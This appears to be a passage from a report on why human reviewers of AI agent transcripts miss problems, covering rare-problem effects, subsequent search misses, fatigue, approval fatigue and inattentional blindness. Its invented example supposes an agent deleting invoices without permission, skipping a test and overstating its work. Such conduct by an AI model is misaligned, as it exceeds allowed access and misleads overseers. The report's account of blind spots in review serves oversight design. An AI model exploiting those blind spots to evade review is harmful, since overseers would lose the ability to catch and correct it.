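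### Incentives and compulsory second looks

Changing the rewards for finding different targets can partly offset the effect of rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward favoured one target and prevalence favoured another, prevalence had the stronger effect.

A bonus for each problem found would probably lead reviewers to flag transcripts on weaker evidence, which would produce more false alarms. In the example, bringing detection back from 60% to 75% only by lowering that standard of evidence would raise false alarms from about 190 to 499, or about 100 more for each extra problem caught. Those false alarms are easier to justify when reviewers are looking for deleted databases than when they are looking for skipped tests.

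Several methods of making people look again have failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues list a compulsory delay before answering, and eye trackers that showed people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) split each display in half, which didn't reduce the effect either (*Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*). These failures are a reason to be wary of rules such as a minimum reading time, because a reviewer can keep a transcript open for ten minutes without searching it.

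One change of instructions did eliminate the effect. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. People often picked the real target when there was one, but they also had to pick something in every display without one, which amounts to a false alarm rate of 100%. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect came back.

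A team could ask reviewers to mark the most suspicious line in every transcript. Reviewers might then find line 9 of the invented example more often, and a line is much quicker to check than a whole transcript. But someone would still have to judge 10,000 marked lines, at most 20 of which would be real problems, and would be just as tempted to dismiss them.

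## How finding one problem leads reviewers to miss others

Finding one problem in a transcript may make a reviewer less likely to find the next. Psychologists call this kind of oversight a subsequent search miss. It matters most when the first problem is minor, because a reviewer could write up a failed test and overlook a deleted folder further down. The evidence comes mainly from studies of people searching X-rays and simple pictures of letters, and researchers disagree about how large the effect is.

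### From X-rays to letters

Tuddenham, a radiologist, suggested in 1962 that someone who finds one abnormality in an X-ray becomes satisfied with that explanation and stops looking. Researchers therefore called the effect "satisfaction of search" for decades. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that nobody tested Tuddenham's idea for about 30 years.

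In 1990, Berbaum and colleagues used a design that later experiments followed. They took chest X-rays that showed a real abnormality and made a copy of each with an artificial lung nodule added. Radiologists judged both versions and rated their confidence. They detected the original abnormality less well when the nodule was present, and because the images were otherwise identical, the nodule must have caused the difference. Later studies reported similar losses in X-rays of the abdomen, of bones and of patients with several injuries.

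These experiments measured the effect of a second abnormality being present, which differs slightly from the effect of finding it. Adamo, Cox and colleagues (2019) point out in *How to correctly put the “subsequent” in subsequent search miss errors* that some of the experiments included cases in which the radiologist had missed the nodule, and others didn't check which abnormality the radiologist found first.

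The reason the radiologists missed abnormalities also seems to have changed between the early and later studies, and nobody knows why. In the early chest studies, they detected fewer abnormalities but raised as many false alarms as before. In later studies with computed radiographs, a digital form of X-ray, detections and false alarms both fell, so the radiologists had apparently become more reluctant to report anything.

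The 2021 review cites an estimate that subsequent search misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of error in reading X-rays. Because this is an upper figure for only some errors, it is a poor guide to how often reviewers typically miss a problem after finding another.

*Generalized "satisfaction of search"* (Fleck, Samei and Mitroff, 2010) reports ten experiments that tested for this effect outside medicine, in untrained people. In the most widely copied design, people look for Ts among shapes that resemble Ls. Some Ts are dark and easy to see, and others are pale. People who had found a dark T were more likely to miss a pale one in the same display. The effect also appeared when both Ts were pale, and its size depended on factors such as how common each type of target was. Radiologists' training and the features of X-rays therefore can't be the whole cause.

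### Is the second problem simply harder to find?

People usually find the easier of two targets first, so the second is harder on average. They will miss the second more often even if finding the first did not impair their search for it.

Suppose 1,000 transcripts each contain a failed test and an unauthorised deletion. Reviewers find the failed test in 90% of them and the deletion in 65%, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. When they find both, they find the deletion first one time in five. These rates come from an example about visual targets in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020).

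| What the reviewer finds | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| The failed test, then the deletion | 468 |
| The deletion, then the failed test | 117 |
| Only the failed test | 315 |
| Only the deletion | 65 |
| Neither | 35 |

Psychologists have usually looked only at cases where people found the other target first. In this example, there are 783 such transcripts, and reviewers went on to find the deletion in 468 of them, or 60%. This is five percentage points below 65% because the calculation leaves out the transcripts in which the deletion was easy enough to find first. Across all 1,000 transcripts, reviewers found 650 deletions, or exactly 65%, so there is no real loss.

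More generally, let P be the detection rate for the deletion when it is the only problem, and s the share of double finds in which it comes second. If the first find does no harm, the usual calculation should give

expected rate = (P × s) ÷ (P × s + 1 − P)

If P is 0.65 and s is 0.8, the expected rate is 0.60. If the deletion always comes second, s is 1 and the expected rate equals P, so there is no bias.

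Adamo, Cox and colleagues tried to remove the bias by comparing searches for the same target with and without a second target present. They made three versions of every display, one with both Ts and one with each T alone. Sixty students searched the displays, with up to 15 seconds for each display. For half the students, one T was dark and the other pale, while for the other half everything in the displays was black.

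| Detection rate | Pale Ts | Black Ts |
|---|---|---|
| All Ts that appeared alone | 64% | 79% |
| Only those that matched a second target | 62% | 77% |
| Second targets, after a first find | 45% | 55% |

The matched comparison gives a loss of 17 points for pale Ts and 22 for black ones, only about two points less than the usual calculation. Nearly every student showed some loss.

Becker and colleagues object that two identical displays aren't always equally difficult, because a person's attention varies from moment to moment. If the layout determined which T was easier, then in displays where students found the pale T before the dark one, they should also have found the pale T faster when each appeared alone. They did so in fewer than half of these displays. With the average rates from the experiment, the formula above predicts that students would find about 56% of the pale Ts even if finding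 the first T did no harm. They found 45%, so the loss is roughly 11 percentage points rather than 17.

In two of Becker and colleagues' own experiments, 59 people looked for Ts and Os. The usual calculation showed a significant loss in both experiments, but the correction removed the effect entirely.

The formula may overcorrect, however, because it assumes that the two finds are independent. Someone who is alert at that moment is likely to find both targets, and someone whose mind has wandered may find neither. This would hide some of the harm from a first find, so the true loss for the pale Ts is probably between 11 and 17 points.

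A team could measure the effect on its own reviewers with two versions of the same seeded transcript, one with the failed test and one without. The deletion should be in the same place in both, because its position could affect how often reviewers find it. Different reviewers should read each version, and the team should compare how often each group reports the deletion, regardless of what they find first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the reporting rate from 75% to 64%, the team would need about 270 readings of each version.

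### Why a first find might do harm

Tuddenham attributed these misses to people stopping their search too early. The first tests found evidence against this. In 1991, Berbaum and colleagues found that radiologists spent as long on X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one. A 1995 study did find shorter searches, but the radiologists reached its 30-second time limit on more than 80% of images. A 2013 eye-tracking study found that people rarely stop searching immediately after finding a first target letter.

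In 2018, Adamo's research group revived the idea that people miss second targets because they stop searching too soon. People who quit sooner after a first find missed more second targets, even after the researchers controlled for sustained attention, which they measured in a separate test. In another experiment, people who expected a second target searched for longer. People who quit early may differ in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't prove that quitting causes the misses. But the idea is compatible with the earlier results, because a person can keep searching for a while after the first find and still stop too soon.

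A second explanation is that after finding one target, people look for more like it. The luggage-screening game described earlier is a good test of this because it has almost 100 kinds of banned item. Players missed fewer second items when they shared the first item's colour or category (a gun and bullets, for example), and fewest when the two items were identical. *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search* also cites experiments in which the effect shrank as the two targets shared more features. But some effect remained even for identical items, so looking for similar things can't be the only cause. These comparisons mostly rely on the usual calculation, which is fair only if detection rates for single targets, and the order in which people find the two, are about the same for similar and different pairs.

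The third explanation is that the first target found takes up working memory or attention. People missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared from the display as soon as they found it. Clutter around a target made no difference when it was the only target, but made it harder to find once people had found another, as if they had less attention left to deal with the clutter.

Some of this interference is very brief. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff (2012), in *Self-Induced attentional blink*, tracked the eyes of 28 people and found that they were worse at recognising a second T if they looked at it between about 0.14 and 0.4 seconds after the first. At 240 words a minute, a reader covers fewer than two words in 0.4 seconds, so the effect is unlikely to matter much for transcripts. Remembering the details of one problem while reading on could matter more.

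The explanations may be parts of the same process. In *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors*, Adamo and Schmidt propose that the first target a person finds becomes the pattern they search for next. Keeping this pattern in mind uses up memory and biases the search towards similar targets. The 2021 review predicts that this bias should fade as the search continues, but describes the theory as largely untested.

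People miss second targets either because they never look at them or because they look but don't recognise them as targets. *Grabbing Your Attention* (Adamo, 2016) reports that people never looked at 55% of the second letters they missed in the 2013 study. In a study of chest X-rays, however, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. One likely reason for the difference is that a T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, while an abnormality can resemble normal anatomy. Many problems in transcripts, such as the skipped test, are more like the abnormalities, so making reviewers read to the end would prevent only some of the misses.

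### Where the effect is weak or absent

Clark, Cain and colleagues (2010) had people look for tools and bottles among other objects that were easy to tell apart. People did no worse when a display contained both than when it contained one. The effect may therefore be weaker for problems that are obvious once a reviewer reaches them, such as a command that deletes a folder, than for problems that take some thought to recognise, such as an overstated claim.

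Radiologists' results also vary. In a 1994 study of patients with several injuries, the two abnormalities were on separate X-ray films of what was supposedly the same patient. There was no significant effect across all the cases. It appeared only when the researchers left out the 15% of cases in which the radiologist had missed the added injury, which is the kind of selection that Becker and colleagues warn about. This is weak evidence that a find in one document harms the search of another, so a problem in one transcript may not affect how well a reviewer reads the next. (The programmers who seemed more careful after a visible failure were also moving on to a separate task.)

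The measured effect can change even when people find second targets just as often. *Great expectations* describes an experiment in which two groups received slightly different instructions. One group found both targets in 56% of two-target displays and the other in 53%, which is not a significant difference. The measured effect still differed significantly between the groups, because it also depends on how well people find targets that appear alone.

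Code review is closer to transcript review, and the evidence from it is mostly reassuring. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, developers who found one defect were no less likely to find the other. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalıklı and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review a code change and showed some of them another reviewer's comment about a bug. When the comment was about a kind of bug that developers don't normally look for, those who saw it were more likely to find another bug of that kind and no less likely to find other kinds.

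This fits the idea that finding one problem directs people towards similar ones, but the expected drop in finding different problems didn't appear. The study didn't test subsequent search misses directly, because the developers read about a first bug that somebody else had found. With 85 developers divided into groups, a drop of ten points could also easily have gone unnoticed.

### A failed test followed by a deletion

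In a longer version of the invoice transcript, the leap-day test fails early on for a reason unrelated to the agent's change. Forty pages later, the agent runs short of disk space and deletes a folder of old invoices without permission. The reviewer notices the failed test, looks into it and correctly decides it is harmless.

The explanations predict different mistakes. A reviewer who feels they have dealt with the odd part might skim the remaining forty pages. A reviewer who is now thinking about tests might look for skipped or rewritten tests and pay less attention to file commands. A reviewer who is still wondering whether the failure really predated the change might read the deletion but forget that the agent had no permission to delete anything.

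The experiments show that people who find one target in a picture can become worse at finding another in the same picture. Applying this to transcripts is an inference. Applying it to a harmless failure is a further inference, because people in the experiments found and reported a real first target, while the reviewer here examined the failure and dismissed it. Dismissing a false lead might do no harm if people miss the second target because they feel the job is done, but it could be just as bad as reporting a real problem if they miss it because of the attention they spent on the first.

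The timescale is different too. In the letter experiments, people had 15 seconds to find both targets, but reading forty pages could take an hour, and the reviewer may stop thinking about the test before finishing. Skimming could last longer, since a reviewer who has decided that a transcript is basically fine may keep believing that until the end.

The effect on a large review is probably modest. Suppose that 10 of the 20 problem transcripts in the set of 10,000 also contain a harmless oddity that the reviewer notices first. A loss of 11 to 22 points, as in the letter experiments, would mean one or two more misses. The loss would matter less if the first find were a real problem that the reviewer reported, because someone would probably investigate the transcript further. But an investigator who checked only the reported line would still miss the deletion.

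### Splitting up the search

The most promising remedy is to stop after finding one problem and search again later. Cain, Biggs and colleagues (2014), in *A Little Bit of History Repeating*, ended each search as soon as a person clicked on a letter. They later showed the same display without that letter, and the person searched it for any others.

| When the display came back | People | Pale Ts found when alone | Pale Ts found after a dark one |
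|---|---|---|---|
| After half a second | 12 students and others | 60% | 50% |
| After two to four other displays | 58 students and others | 61% | 61% |
| After two to four other displays | 29 airport screeners | 60% | 63% |

The longer break seems to have removed the effect, even for people who knew that the display was a repeat. Extra time can't explain this, because people also got a fresh 15 seconds after the half-second pause. The evidence is a bit weaker than it looks in the table, though. Only one group of 12 had exactly the same displays as the half-second group, and they still showed a loss of five points, which could be due to chance. Cain and colleagues also warn that real scenes may be easier to remember than letters, so people might still remember the first find when they return.

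A reviewer could record the first problem in a transcript, read a few other transcripts and then reread the first one. In the running example, rereading all 514 reported transcripts at 5.5 minutes each would take only about 47 hours, compared with about 920 for the first reading. But this wouldn't include the transcript with the failed test that the reviewer dismissed, because the reviewer wouldn't have reported it. To include such cases, reviewers would also have to mark transcripts in which they had investigated something and decided it was harmless.

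Rereading a transcript can catch only some of the problems a reviewer missed. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, distinguish misses due to chance from those likely to recur when the same person sees the same display again. A reviewer who overlooked a file deletion while thinking about a test may well notice it on a second reading, but one who thinks agents are generally allowed to delete old files will probably accept it again.

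Reviewers could also make a separate pass for each kind of problem. Cain and colleagues mention a proposal for baggage screeners to search first for guns and then for bombs. Adamo cites experiments in which people were slower and less accurate when they looked for two kinds of target than for one. Each display in those experiments contained at most one target, so the results support searching for one thing at a time but don't show that it prevents subsequent search misses. A second full pass would also double the 920 hours. Separate passes make more sense for problems that leave an easily searchable trace. A reviewer can search a transcript for file deletions in a few minutes, but has to read much more of it to judge whether the agent overstated what it had done.

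Several other remedies have done little in radiology. Cain and colleagues report that checklists and changes to the order in which radiologists report abnormalities did not eliminate the effect. According to the 2021 review, software that marked suspicious areas made no difference in one study. Injected dyes that make some abnormalities stand out increased the misses, possibly because they drew attention away from the rest of the image. A tool that highlights suspicious lines in a transcript could have the same drawback. Radiologists did make fewer subsequent search misses when they described their search aloud, but the researchers had asked them to do this for another reason, so it needs a proper test. A similar approach for transcripts, asking reviewers to write a sentence about each part, would be easy to try.

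Cain and colleagues recommend that airports rescan any bag in which the software has shown a fictitious threat, because finding the fake could cause a screener to miss a real one. Reviewers could likewise miss a real problem if a team inserted a fake one into a real transcript. Teams can avoid this by using a separate transcript for each seeded case.

Using a second reader who doesn't know about the first finding may not solve the problem. Cain and colleagues consider their results consistent with having a second person search each image, but they didn't test it. The new reader would still come across the failed test and could be distracted by it in the same way. To prevent this, the team would have to remove the failure from the transcript or tell the reader that someone had already dealt with it. The experiment by Spadini and colleagues gives some reason to think that telling the reader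 would do little harm. Hiding the first finding may still help for a different reason, by keeping the two readers' judgements independent.

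## What fatigue and long sessions do to detection

Reviewers can miss problems at any time of day because the problems are rare or because they have already found others. They may also miss more problems the longer they work, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Researchers have studied this effect in laboratories for more than 75 years, but it is much less clear whether it affects people who read at their own pace.

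### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a test that imitated their work. A pointer moved around a blank white dial in equal steps, one per second, and occasionally made a double step, which the observer had to report. There were 12 double steps in 20 minutes, or about 1% of all steps.

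According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15 minutes.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling observers how well they were doing could each reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

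### Why detection falls

One explanation is that sustained attention uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Another is that the task is so dull that people's minds wander. A third is that people start out expecting too many signals and adopt a stricter criterion as they learn how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that supports the third explanation. Observers reported too many signals at first, then gradually adjusted their reports to match the true number.

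False alarms should help show whether reviewers have become less able to detect problems or have adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them, because only a loss of ability lowers d′, the measure of sensitivity. But a reviewer who has stopped paying attention reports nothing, which can look like a mixture of the two.

Easy tasks pose another problem, because false alarms are too rare to measure. Suppose an observer with a d′ of 4 becomes stricter, so that detection falls from 84% to 69%. The false alarm rate falls from 0.13% to 0.02%, but in 200 harmless events the researcher will probably see no false alarms either time. The observer then seems to have lost ability, although only the criterion has changed.

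Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment designed to avoid this, in which people watched a series of words for the names of four-legged animals. Some of the other words named animals without four legs, which produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared only these two kinds of word, they found that people had become stricter over time but no worse at telling the two kinds apart.

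*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites one analysis that found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention over time, but later studies using the same method found reliable evidence only for the stricter criterion and the lapses. Klein and Feltmate think each explanation is partly true, depending on the task.

### Which tasks suffer most

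A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues measured how much sensitivity fell between the start and end of a session, across 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. The average effect size was 0.71, meaning that sensitivity fell by 0.71 times a measure of the random variation in people's scores.

The tasks differed in three ways. In some, people could see everything they needed at once, while in others they had to compare each item with a remembered standard. The items were either simple sensory signals, such as flashes of light, or symbols, such as digits. Items also appeared faster in some tasks than in others.

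| Task | Items | Effect at slow speed (conditions) | Effect at fast speed (conditions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything visible at once | Sensations | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Everything visible at once | Symbols | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Comparison with memory | Sensations | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Comparison with memory | Symbols | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

Earlier reviewers of the research had concluded that sensitivity fell only in fast tasks that relied on memory, but See and her colleagues found a decline in a much wider range of tasks. Some of that decline could be due to the problem with rare false alarms.

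Reading a transcript is most like the tasks in the last row, because the reviewer compares words with an instruction they have to remember. The effects there are fairly large, but they come from only eight conditions, in which people watched for brief signals rather than reading documents.

Performance can also be poor without declining. The National Academies' review describes experiments in which people watched up to 36 sources of signals for several hours. Their performance hardly fell, but they missed signals throughout. Reviewers who do as well at the end of the day as at the start could still have a low detection rate.

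### Does it happen at work?

The largest test took place in the English breast screening programme, where two experts read each woman's mammograms. They normally go through a batch in the same order, so if they tire, they are both at their worst for the same women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in 2016, in which software made the two experts read some batches in opposite orders. The researchers hoped to detect more cancers because each reader would be at their best for different women (trial protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*). The change made no difference to the number of cancers detected among more than a million women at 46 centres.

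A typical batch had 35 women and the average case took 69 seconds, so a batch took about 40 minutes, which is long enough for the decline Mackworth found. But experts often read several batches in a row, so reversing the order of one batch didn't guarantee a fresh reader. At most centres the second expert could also see the first one's decision, which might have hidden a small benefit.

In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the trial's data to see how 360 experts' decisions changed as they read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more.

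| Case since the last break | Women recalled for tests | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| First few | 4.66% | 74 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 61 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55 seconds |

As the experts worked through a batch, they became faster and called back fewer healthy women, while the share of women they found to have cancer did not change significantly. The same pattern appeared when two experts read a batch in opposite orders, so differences between the women at the start and end of a batch can't explain it.

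A small decline in detection is still possible. The published odds ratio implies about 4% fewer cancers found at the 100th case than at the start (95% confidence interval from 11% fewer to 2% more). An earlier study of 610,104 Norwegian women found a statistically significant fall of 5% over the first 100 cases. The two estimates are almost the same, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast the studies. Both declines are small compared with the 30% of cancers that radiologists missed in the study by Evans and colleagues.

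The researchers repeated the analysis ignoring breaks shorter than eight hours, so that the count ran through the whole working day, and detection still did not change significantly. But the analysis stopped at 200 cases, or a few hours of reading, so it doesn't show what happens to detection near the end of a very long shift.

Other field studies are smaller, and their results are mixed. A wartime report found that radar operators' detection fell after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 radar operators found no decline. Airport screeners who could choose when to stop, up to an hour, found as many fictitious threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes.

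Laboratory studies of radiologists may overstate how much detection drops over a session. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six such studies, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues list it among the work that has found a drop. The radiologists in those six studies knew that no patient depended on their answers.

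### Why self-paced reading may hold up better

The double step on Mackworth's clock was over in a moment, so an observer who was daydreaming could not look again. A mammogram, by contrast, stays on the screen until the reader decides, and readers can spend longer on a difficult case or take a break when they feel tired. Twenty-two airport screeners who controlled the timing themselves showed little sign of a decline at low and medium workloads, but they did show one when bags came quickly.

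Transcript reviewers usually have the same control over their pace, which is reassuring unless they have a demanding quota. But the mammography result may not fully carry over, because transcript reviewers could lose more accuracy by speeding up. Experts can tell a surprising amount from a glance at a mammogram, sometimes within a quarter of a second, but a transcript reviewer can't see at a glance that an agent skipped a test on page 60.

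The experts' average time per case fell by about a quarter over 200 cases. If transcript reviewers sped up as much, their time per transcript would fall from 5.5 minutes to about 4.1. Under the random-search formula with a T of 4 minutes, their detection rate would fall from 75% to about 65%. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that a team should watch for reviewers getting faster, even if the reviewers don't feel tired.

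### Do people still read permission requests?

People who approve an agent's actions while it runs make quick decisions many times over, and nearly always give the same answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

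A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything, though they may reject a plan just because they would prefer a different approach.

In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

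The apparent steep decline compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, either early or late. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the late group may have included more people who click through requests quickly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing a product that replaces these requests.

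The early testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so even if fatigue caused the whole decline, keeping every tester fresh would raise the detection rate only to about 17%.

Reducing the number of approval requests may not help much either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action separately. Another first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about types of action, such as spending money, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9.

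The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They mostly chose "ask" and then said yes. A person approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so this isn't a direct test of fatigue, but people didn't use the time they saved to judge the remaining requests better.

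Anthropic reports that users start 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that skips approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the request didn't make the command's effect clear in 31. For example, a request to run a script doesn't show the script's contents, so even a rested and careful user could approve something harmful.

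Some of the decline in scrutiny over a long session may come from learned trust rather than fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that scrutiny depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. A user who approves the 51st request because the first 50 were harmless may not be tired. A break would help a tired user, but it wouldn't change this user's expectation that the next request will be harmless too.

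### Losing skill over months

A reviewer can recover from a tiring afternoon by the next morning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" for a slower change, in which long use of agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them.

The argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, people get less practice at it but must still step in when something unusual goes wrong. A programmer who lets an agent write all the code may gradually become worse at recognising bad code. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on people's approvals, careless approvals could teach the agents to produce work that merely looks right, which would make the agents even harder to oversee.

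The first step is plausible, since the more skilled programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed far more silent defects. But the experiment compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that anybody lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss in other kinds of automated work, developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they present no new data. None of this evidence measures whether transcript reviewers catch fewer problems after six months.

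They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that agents take actions instead of just returning results to evaluate, and are changing too fast for people to adapt. This is a reason to doubt the comparison, but it doesn't show how much skill people lose.

Dedicated reviewers might get better at reading transcripts with practice, because it is their job. Their narrower risk is that they could forget how to do the work the transcripts describe.

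More reliable agents may make the problem worse. Drawing on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people become complacent when an agent nearly always works. This fits the evidence on rare problems, but they don't measure the effect, and Passi is an author of both papers.

### Breaks, rotation and session limits

Breaks are the best-supported way to limit the decline in detection, though most of the evidence comes from laboratories. Mackworth's half-hour break is one example. Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment, in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues note that not every experiment has found a benefit.

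In breast screening, breaks seemed to change how readily experts recalled women more than how well they could detect cancer. After a break of at least 20 minutes, they went back to recalling more women but did not find significantly more cancers. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, had already studied seven readers at one centre and found a higher recall rate in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Breaks could therefore give a transcript team more reports to check but reveal few extra problems.

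Strict session limits have less support. European rules require airport screeners to take a break from continuous viewing every 20 to 30 minutes, and English guidance for cervical screening recommends a break every 10 to 15 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting breast screening experts choose their own breaks and read up to 200 cases in a row. That seems a reasonable starting point for transcripts too, but hours of reading would be a better measure than the number of items, because 200 mammograms take a few hours and 200 transcripts could take weeks.

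Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between tasks, and between working with and without AI, but they don't test either. Moving to another task might work much like a break, because a "break" in the mammography data was any long enough gap between decisions, and some of the experts may have been doing other work in those gaps. Regular practice without AI is a sensible precaution against losing skill, but nobody has shown how much reviewers would need.

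Another suggestion is to plant known errors and give reviewers a break or retraining when they miss one. A single miss is poor evidence of tiredness, because a reviewer who catches 75% of problems misses one in four even when fresh. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 65% between the first and last hour of a session, a team would need about 330 readings of transcripts with planted errors from each of those hours.

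## Why unexpected or plausible behaviour passes review

A rested reviewer with plenty of time can still read the line that shows the unintended behaviour and not flag it. The reviewer may be looking for something else, or may believe the agent's plausible explanation for what it did.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because your attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count the passes between basketball players in white shirts. About half of them don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

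Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) ran a similar test on 24 radiologists, who searched five chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancer. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that 20 of the 24 missed it, and that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. Eye-tracking studies usually count a miss after a direct look as a failure of decision, although these radiologists may never have consciously considered the gorilla.

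Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, used a real patient's scan because radiologists have no reason to look for gorillas. Fifty radiologists marked lung nodules in a series of scans, the last of which also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across. Afterwards, the researchers asked them directly whether that scan had shown either problem. Thirty-three of the radiologists (66%) had missed the mass and 15 (30%) the lymph nodes.

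Another 30 radiologists read the same scan with a checklist of five possible abnormalities. Only one missed the mass and three missed the lymph nodes, so both were easy to see for someone who had them in mind. The checklist may not be the only reason this group did better, because they didn't have to mark every nodule and had more attention left for other abnormalities.

Hults and colleagues use the term inattentional blindness only when people have no reason to expect the object. By that standard, the term applies best to transcript reviewers with one narrow question, such as whether the agent cheated on its tests. Reviewers who must report anything unintended already keep some attention free for surprises, but they can still miss a lot. In a study that Hults and colleagues describe, specialists doing a routine reading of brain scans missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists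 told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in about 55 of the 60, on average.

### Expertise, resemblance and time

Experience doesn't reliably stop people from missing unexpected things. In the study by Williams and colleagues, neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans read per week predicted who would miss the mass. Hults and colleagues describe a survey in which only 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray, with little difference between experienced and inexperienced people. Experience did seem to help police officers in a simulated traffic stop, where 33% of experienced officers and 58% of trainees missed a gun on the dashboard.

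Experts can even do worse than untrained people. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) asked fingerprint analysts and untrained people to compare pairs of prints. They had blended a large gorilla into one print as thickened ridges. Two of 20 analysts noticed it, compared with nine of 20 untrained people, although the analysts spent about twice as long on the prints and were much better at matching them. The difference was significant only when the researchers counted people who mentioned the gorilla after follow-up questions. When the gorilla was small and near the edge of the print, the groups did not differ significantly.

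These results may be mixed because experts learn what to ignore as well as what to look for. Fingerprint analysts learn to disregard ridge thickness because it varies with pressure, whereas a gun matters to any police officer. Experienced transcript reviewers may similarly learn to skip over failed commands, retries and the deletion of temporary files. This would save them time on most transcripts but make them more likely to miss a harmful deletion that looks like routine cleanup.

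People are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are looking for. According to *Transient Signals and Inattentional Blindness in a Multi-object Tracking Task*, twice as many viewers of the basketball video noticed the black gorilla when they were following the team in black. A reviewer looking for skipped tests would therefore probably notice a deleted test, but might overlook a form that the agent submitted to a real website.

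An unexpected object is also easier to miss when it blends into its surroundings. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) tested this with text in *Don't blink*. They gave 90 doctors four written radiology reports and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report had an out-of-place sentence in the middle of a passage about bones. When the sentence was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, 33 of 44 doctors (75%) noticed it, but only 10 of 46 (22%) noticed a normal result from an eye examination.

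Some doctors may have noticed the eye result but thought it too harmless to mention, since the researchers didn't ask about it directly. This experiment is still the most relevant of these to transcripts, because the skipped test in the invented transcript, much like the eye result, is an ordinary entry in the wrong place.

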